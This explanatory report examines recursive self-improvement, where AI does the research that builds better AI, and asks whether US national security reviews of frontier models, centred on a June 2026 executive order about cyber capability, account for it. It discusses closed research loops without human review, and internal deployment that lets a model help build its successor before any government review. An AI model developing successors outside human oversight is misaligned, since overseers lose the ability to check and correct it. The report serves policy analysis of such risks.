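# Recursive self-improvement as a concern in national security reviews of frontier AI models

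## What does recursive self-improvement mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better. It was a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at some of the companies that build them. By then, US senators and representatives, AI companies and policy institutes were asking for government reviews of the most capable models to include checks for RSI.

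In one possible turn of the process, a model already working inside an AI company proposes a change to how the company trains models, such as a new rule for choosing training text. The model writes the code, trains two small models, one with the new rule and one without, and compares their scores. It judges that the rule helps, and the rule goes into the company's next large training run. That run produces a successor that is better at many things, including proposing and testing such changes. The second turn therefore goes faster than the first or finds a bigger improvement.

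AI models already do part of this on a small scale. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an exercise in which staff give each new Claude some code that trains a small AI model and ask for the fastest version that still passes a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which produces faster code but not a new Claude. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real savings in training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. People also set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and Anthropic still finds Claude well behind its researchers at choosing goals.

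### What AI research consists of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training run adjusts using large amounts of data and computing power. Much of the human effort goes into the work surrounding that run, which Anthropic divides into engineering (writing code, setting up the computing infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea).

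Epoch AI, a research organisation, breaks AI research down more finely, into six phases. Researchers decide what to work on, design ideas and specifications, build code and datasets, run training and evaluations (tests of what a model can do), analyze the results, and communicate them. Epoch AI drew up this list because the standard US catalogue of occupations is too coarse. The catalogue's first task for computer research scientists is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI, applies Epoch AI's list to the output of their coding agents, models that can take actions such as running programs and reading the results. Between January and August 2026 the agents' output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. OpenAI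 also points out that a failure at any one step can hold up the entire research process. This is a reason to be cautious about figures on how much code AI writes, since coding is only one part of that process.

All of this depends on internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before the model's public release. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output, for instance, marks separate points for internal access to Mythos Preview and for its release. A model could therefore contribute to its successor while nobody outside the company has access to either.

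In a national security review, a government examines a model, or has others examine it, usually before release, to find capabilities that threaten national security. The US review order of June 2026 centres on cyber capability.

### From Good's essay to "seed AI"

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines might learn and improve until they outstripped "our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). The classic statement of the idea came from Turing's wartime colleague Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person.

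Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" he wrote, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes this proviso in full, but retellings often leave it out, though it is the part of the argument closest to a government's concern.

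Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date. It does depend on two assumptions. Good starts with a machine that already outdoes people at everything, so the argument does not cover a long period in which AI does some of the research and people do the rest. Good also says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which ignores the chance that each better design is harder to find than the last.

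The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it its meaning in writings from 2001 and 2007 about "seed AI", a starting system from which better ones would grow. Under his definition, a system must improve its own ability to make improvements. A chess program that learns to play better chess doesn't qualify, because it is no better at improving chess programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from the same years, is the strictest version of the idea. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Practical systems can't produce such proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent descendant, tests its modifications on coding benchmarks instead and keeps an archive of them.

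### Current definitions

In 2026 the term moved from this small literature into company reports, news stories and job advertisements, and people began to use it for different things.

The strictest usage requires full autonomy. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer for the news site Axios, describes recursive self-improvement as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Anthropic similarly defines it as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

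The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code, becomes meaningfully more capable, and uses the improved version to make further improvements, "creating a compounding feedback loop". The definition can apply even if people are still involved. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to emerge gradually across models, tools and the software that connects them, rather than at a single moment.

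OpenAI reports "progress toward RSI" while people still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale or release. It reserves "full RSI" for something it does not yet know how to reach safely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the company's meaning as AI that helps to develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. Everyday usage is looser. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes a team called RSI whose task is to automate research workflows and make researchers more productive.

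These definitions also differ on what the "self" is. It could be one model that edits its own code, a line of models in which each helps to build the next, or a whole company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical treatment, uses the broadest definition and models the entire research system, including human researchers if necessary. The important quantities in its model are how much a gain in AI capability speeds up research and how long that takes. In the critical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the agents in use now are many copies with the same training, and that a loop that feeds on its own output without fresh variety will tend to converge, much as a microphone next to its own loudspeaker produces a howl. On that view, the boundary of the "self" matters because a system that uses people and outside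 data has a source of correction that a closed system lacks.

### Two axes

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts the field by two questions.

A self-improving system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through further training, the evaluator that defines what counts as "better", or the research process itself. Systems also differ in how closed the loop is, which the survey measures by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a software test validates changes, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review.

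Four cases show how far apart things with the same name can be.

| Case | What improves | Who validates the change | What the next round starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model corrects its own answer | One answer | The model, or an outside check | The same model |
| A model trains on its own outputs | The model's weights | An automatic check, with people auditing | The retrained model |
| Agents tune training code | The code that trains or runs models | Automatic tests, with people controlling adoption | The same agents, until a successor replaces them |
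| AI runs a research group | The research process and the models it produces | AI, within whatever goals people have set | The new models, if they take over the research |

Self-Refine, a method from 2023, is the standard example of the first case: the model drafts, criticises its draft and revises. Its weights don't change, and the gain disappears when the session ends. The loop is easy to close fully because nobody needs to review anything, but it may achieve little. One experiment that Chen and colleagues describe put models from three providers through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. After a single outside check in the third round, they began adding new information again.

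In the second case, the gain lasts. Under a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and developers train it on the attempts that reach the correct answer. The retrained model then writes the next batch, so the process is recursive in a narrow sense. However, the correct answers come from outside the model, and they limit how much it can improve.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, belongs to the third. It proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and it bases its next proposals on the best ones. It found faster routines for multiplying matrices, which takes up most of a model's computing time, and better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development. AlphaEvolve works on problems where a program can measure success, such as how fast a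 routine runs.

The nearest published system to the fourth case is A-Evolve-Training. It ran all of post-training (the stage that refines a model after its first, largest training run) for a model with 30 billion weights, over four rounds and several weeks, with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed 8th of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system showed research judgement by detecting that its internal measure of progress was rising while the external score stood still, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning. However, people had chosen the objective and the range of options, and the loop would become recursive only if the newly trained model took over running the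 next round.

Agents do much worse when they have to frame the investigation themselves. Salvaggio reports a summer 2026 test that gave agents the research questions, but not the text, of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors graded the attempts. The agents could build the experimental setup, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Fortune (2026) describes the same gap in OpenAI's plans. The company says it has an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have, by March 2028, an automated researcher that could set its own questions.

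Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process of improvement. Nearly all the papers they found are about bounded self-refinement. They acknowledge that their sample misses unpublished work inside the leading companies, where a gap matters most.

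### Three conditions

Most uses of the term conflate three claims: AI does the research, people are not involved, and the gains compound, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier or faster to find. Any of these can be true without the others.

If AI cuts the time between model generations from twelve months to six and the gap then stays at six, AI is doing a great deal of research, but the gains are not compounding. If the gap keeps shrinking, to five months and then four, because each model is a better researcher than the last, the gains are compounding, even if people choose the direction throughout. The self-criticism experiment ran without human involvement and produced almost no gains. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* and the Institute for Security and Technology base their definitions on the third condition, the absence of human involvement, while Scribner and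 Anthropic base theirs on the second, compounding gains.

Even a strict test for recursion leaves the third condition open. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) includes a census of self-improving systems, which counts a system only if it reads evidence from its own runs, modifies its own data, weights or surrounding software, uses the modified version as the basis for the next round, and reports a measured result. A system could meet all four criteria and still gain less with every round. No definition can settle whether real gains would grow or shrink, because that depends on the difficulty of research and the supply of computing power.

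The choice among these conditions explains most of the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement "has begun". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that a kind of it has gone on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) recounts that OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as a model that had helped to engineer itself. OpenAI later wrote of "early signs" of RSI in its systems. These are all claims about AI doing part of the research. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the prospect "distant", but it is referring to systems that oversee, design and engineer their own improvements in an endless loop.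 Scribner likewise concludes that RSI "isn't here yet".

These writers are looking at much the same facts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The figure shows that AI does a substantial share of the research, but not whether the resulting improvements compound. The Institute for Security and Technology describes recursive self-improvement as "now emerging" inside frontier companies. Its definition requires a feedback loop that compounds, but its evidence is that AI systems automate more and more of their own development.

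The ambiguity affects which models a government would review. A rule calling for review of any model "capable of recursive self-improvement" would cover models that have been on sale for years if it used the term in Thickstun's sense. In Anthropic's sense, it would have covered no models when the company published its essay.

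## Would AI that does AI research set off runaway progress?

Two opposing effects determine whether the gains from AI research compound. Better AI supplies more research labour, which speeds up the search for improvements. But each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas, which slows the search. The economist Charles Jones published a model of this tension in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and much of the recent mathematical work on recursive self-improvement adapts it.

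That work usually considers a narrow case, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. Researchers call this a software-driven intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

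### The growth model

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many copies of a model without any loss of ability, S has doubled. Let E be research effort. The model is then:

growth rate of S = E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make S grow twice as fast. Economists usually set it below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

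When people do all the research, E doesn't depend on S, and a company has to keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to S, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β). The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

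Suppose S first doubles in 6.0 months, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, so that r is 1.2. That doubling also doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52. But new ideas become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The growth rate is then 7% higher, so the next doubling takes 5.6 months and the one after that 5.2. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by 10% with each doubling, so the doubling times are 6.0, 6.7 and 7.4 months.

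Progress can accelerate slowly even when r is above 1. With r at 1.2 in this example, the pace of progress takes nearly seven years to rise tenfold. That requires about 33 doublings, by which time S would be ten billion times its starting value, and software may reach its limits long before then. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Their λ is higher than the standard model allows, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. With the same r but λ set to 1, the tenfold rise takes about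 23 months.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress either, because the arrival of AI researchers could itself be a very large jump in E. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 to do a day's worth of human research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas frontier companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models. If such a workforce arrived suddenly and made progress ten times as fast, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75, progress would then gradually slow, returning to its old pace after 22 doublings. Those doublings would take about four years instead of eleven. For a government worried about how much time it has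 to react, this temporary burst could matter as much as a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Most estimates of r come from historical data. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

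Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this to inference efficiency, the computing power needed to run a finished model. Tadepalli pools four estimates, giving most attention to how fast the computing power needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. The pooled estimate is that efficiency improves about 2.5 times a year, while staff numbers at the leading companies grow about 2.4 times a year. In logarithms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so their ratio, r, is 1.07.

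Earlier estimates used other measures of efficiency. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, compared efficiency doubling times in several areas of software with the growth in research input. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, followed this up with a simulation that also includes the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the ultimate limits of software. At Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ege Erdil and colleagues had looked at computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli compares most of these figures:

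| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

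Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below 1. The figure for language models is the most relevant and among the most favourable to an explosion, but it may be too high. Companies increased their computing power enormously over the same years, and Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs and small ones in small runs. Attributing such gains to research alone would overstate what research could do with a fixed stock of chips.

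Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. The measures of effort are also rough. Ho and Whitfill count the distinct authors who publish in a field, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields.

Researchers disagree on how fast efficiency is growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for training that range from 1.5 times a year at small scale to 10 times a year for the whole development process. Dividing these by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of about 0.5 to 2.7, so progress could either fade quickly or become a rapid runaway. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

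### When AI does only part of the research

The basic model starts once AI has taken over all of the research. It also assumes that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. Tadepalli finds that assumption implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Runaway progress requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but people still have to do the rest, which limits the overall pace. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

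Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task (by how long a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds that the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before, given how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths in METR's test set. This puts returns on the capability side at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

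Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and progress ran away in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only reflect how much existing estimates differ. The simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency growth matters most. Progress never ran away in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The capability side also rests on the questionable assumption that longer tasks are harder. An experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to decide which idea to drop, and a model that can write code for a week may still decide badly.

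Cunningham and colleagues estimate the point at which partly automated research would begin to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is about 1, the process sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which means each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

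They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff have reported being about four times as productive with AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider that an overestimate, and even a fourfold gain is well short of the more than ninefold gain that 15% per point would produce. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so it would understate the current gain per point if each new point helps more than the last.

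### The compute bottleneck

To find out whether a change to training works, researchers usually have to train a model with it. A million additional AI researchers would need chips for their experiments, and many of them might be left waiting if the number of chips stayed the same. This compute bottleneck is probably the most important objection to a software-driven explosion.

How much limited compute would slow progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, written σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies raise their ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and better thinking can make up for fewer experiments without limit. Researchers might design each experiment more carefully or choose more wisely which ones to run. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed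 amount of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

Software progress could still speed up a great deal before compute limits it. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. But the result is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute have equal weight in the standard formula, research effort can rise at most 32-fold when σ is 0.83, and can only double when it is 0.5.

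In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ using 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They tested whether the companies used more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies did, by enough to give a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

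Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with a different definition of an experiment. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the company's largest, progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments the company can afford, rather than on its total compute. The largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing became cheaper. Companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if additional staff could not replace experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

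Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a software-driven explosion can only occur if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. More efficient algorithms would not remove this constraint, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

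I would give neither estimate much weight, since both depend on a large guess.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

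Those who doubt the bottleneck point out that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI without progress stopping. This is good evidence against a low σ for raw compute, but weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, whose number may have changed much less.

Another reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Researchers already sometimes extrapolate from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think AI could find better ways to do so. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. However, Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the ceiling once, and AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation to keep raising it.

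Fixed computing power could also limit how useful new ideas are. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, better ones will eventually need more chips to be of any use. But companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year and searched accordingly. With a fixed supply, they might search for different ones.

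### Time, data and evaluation

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, although a new AI model takes time to train. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the case where each turn of the feedback loop takes a definite length of time. In an older example by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in half a year, and so on. After four years, the speed is infinite. Ord proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each turn shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every turn takes at least, say, a month, this can't happen, no matter how much each turn achieves.

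Ord's result still allows growth to be faster than exponential with turns of fixed length, as long as each turn brings a large enough gain. But it casts doubt on some of the timings from the continuous model. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling of software efficiency takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. To keep to that schedule, companies would have to get most of their gains without training a new model from scratch, or get several doublings from each new model. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run as a possible way around the delay, but say it's unclear how far this can go.

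Ord also points out that these models mostly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Increases in the AI's intelligence could add to that explosion, but nobody has a good way to model this effect.

Data is another constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have got around this by training models on their own successful attempts, as STaR does. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change some training code and measure the result. It is less suited to biology, where feedback often requires slow and expensive laboratory work.

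The need for a reliable check could make progress uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow kind, so AI could rapidly get better at optimising AI while improving much more slowly at other work. A system working mostly against its own benchmarks could also get better at the benchmarks and little else.

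Even within AI research, quick gains in one part may soon stop adding to overall progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total computing power needed would fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts".

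Nathan Lambert expects many small losses of this kind to add up. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that AI is transforming research and engineering jobs, and expects "socially destabilizing" changes within a few years. But Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, a bigger improvement from each model than from the last, and no buildup of friction. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three conditions and that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, partly because adding more agents to a problem produces more repetition.

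In the growth model, more repetition lowers λ. If β is 0.5 and repetition among millions of similar agents lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.45, r falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the acceleration fades. No published estimate of r comes from a workforce like that, so Lambert's argument is hard to test against the historical figures. Better coordination among agents could also raise λ.

### Who expects an acceleration

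Chan and colleagues think that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and that the evidence, though preliminary, suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. Their group includes the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, and it could come true without runaway progress.

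A forecasting study that METR published in August 2025 addressed acceleration more directly. Participants estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. They made these estimates before the advances of 2026.

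Some people have since changed their minds, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel predicts that AI will equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reason is how fast AI advanced in mathematics.

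Mathematics shows that AI can go from assisting with research to leading it very quickly. However, a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing an idea about training may take thousands of chips. The comparison is therefore strongest for the parts of AI research where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and weakest where the compute bottleneck would apply.

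Ege Erdil, whose study of computer chess produced the lowest estimate of r, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later in November, but still gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leads to AI better than any human expert. The start of 2029 was then little more than two years away.

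Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less concerned with when AI will reach a given level. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast the effects arrive. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Economic data give them some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

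This argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI companies. Hospitals and banks may take years to reorganise around a new model, but AI companies can deploy it internally for AI research straight away. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay many effects of an acceleration in AI research, but not necessarily the acceleration itself.

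## What do government reviews of frontier models look for now?

The published federal rules do not instruct US reviewers to check whether progress is accelerating inside an AI company. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, bases review on a model's cyber capability, meaning its skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The order does not mention self-improvement or AI research. It is hard to tell whether reviewers look for either anyway, because their benchmark is classified and the review framework is unpublished.

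### From Mythos to the executive order

The focus on cyber capability comes from the event that prompted the order, Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model, which had excelled at the company's exercise in speeding up training code, could also find highly complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. This cuts the time hackers need to launch an attack. By early June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic was crediting the model with finding thousands of such vulnerabilities.

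The White House first planned to ask for more than it eventually did. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that the draft order called on developers to give the government access to covered models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited top AI executives. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly because David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had raised concerns.

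Twelve days later, Trump privately signed a version with a 30-day window. BGR calls it scaled back from the draft, while Lennett calls it nearly identical, so the shorter window may have been the main change.

### The text of the order

Much of the order is about defending computers. Agencies must harden the government's own systems and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. They must also form a clearinghouse where the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for vulnerabilities. Section 3 covers the review of models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes this section as the most consequential for AI developers.

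The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to carry out section 3: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency.

The agencies' first task was to create classified tests of how skilled AI models are at advanced cyber work, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's assistant for science and technology. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

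The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development would count as covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

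Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

This design suits cyber risk. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous to organisations that haven't fixed them yet, so giving banks and utilities a head start reduces the harm its release could do. A model that excels at AI research poses a different problem, because a company can use it to develop its successor without releasing it.

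Suppose a company begins using a model internally on 1 January and plans to share it with trusted partners on 1 May. The government's 30-day period would begin on 1 April, after the company had used the model in its research for three months. The draft's 90-day period would have begun at the end of January. The company could ask about the model's status sooner, but the order doesn't require it to. If the company never planned to release the model, neither period would have a start date.

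### The June interventions

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The public lost all access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). That may be because a company can't quickly tell which of its users are foreign. The government later withdrew the controls.

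The next case involved no formal measure. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning to open access to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

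The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the order's deadline for setting a threshold and designing a framework. Both interventions came before that date, so officials were influencing releases before the system for reviewing them was due to exist.

### A framework without a public text

Three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including how a review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether taking part was really voluntary. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

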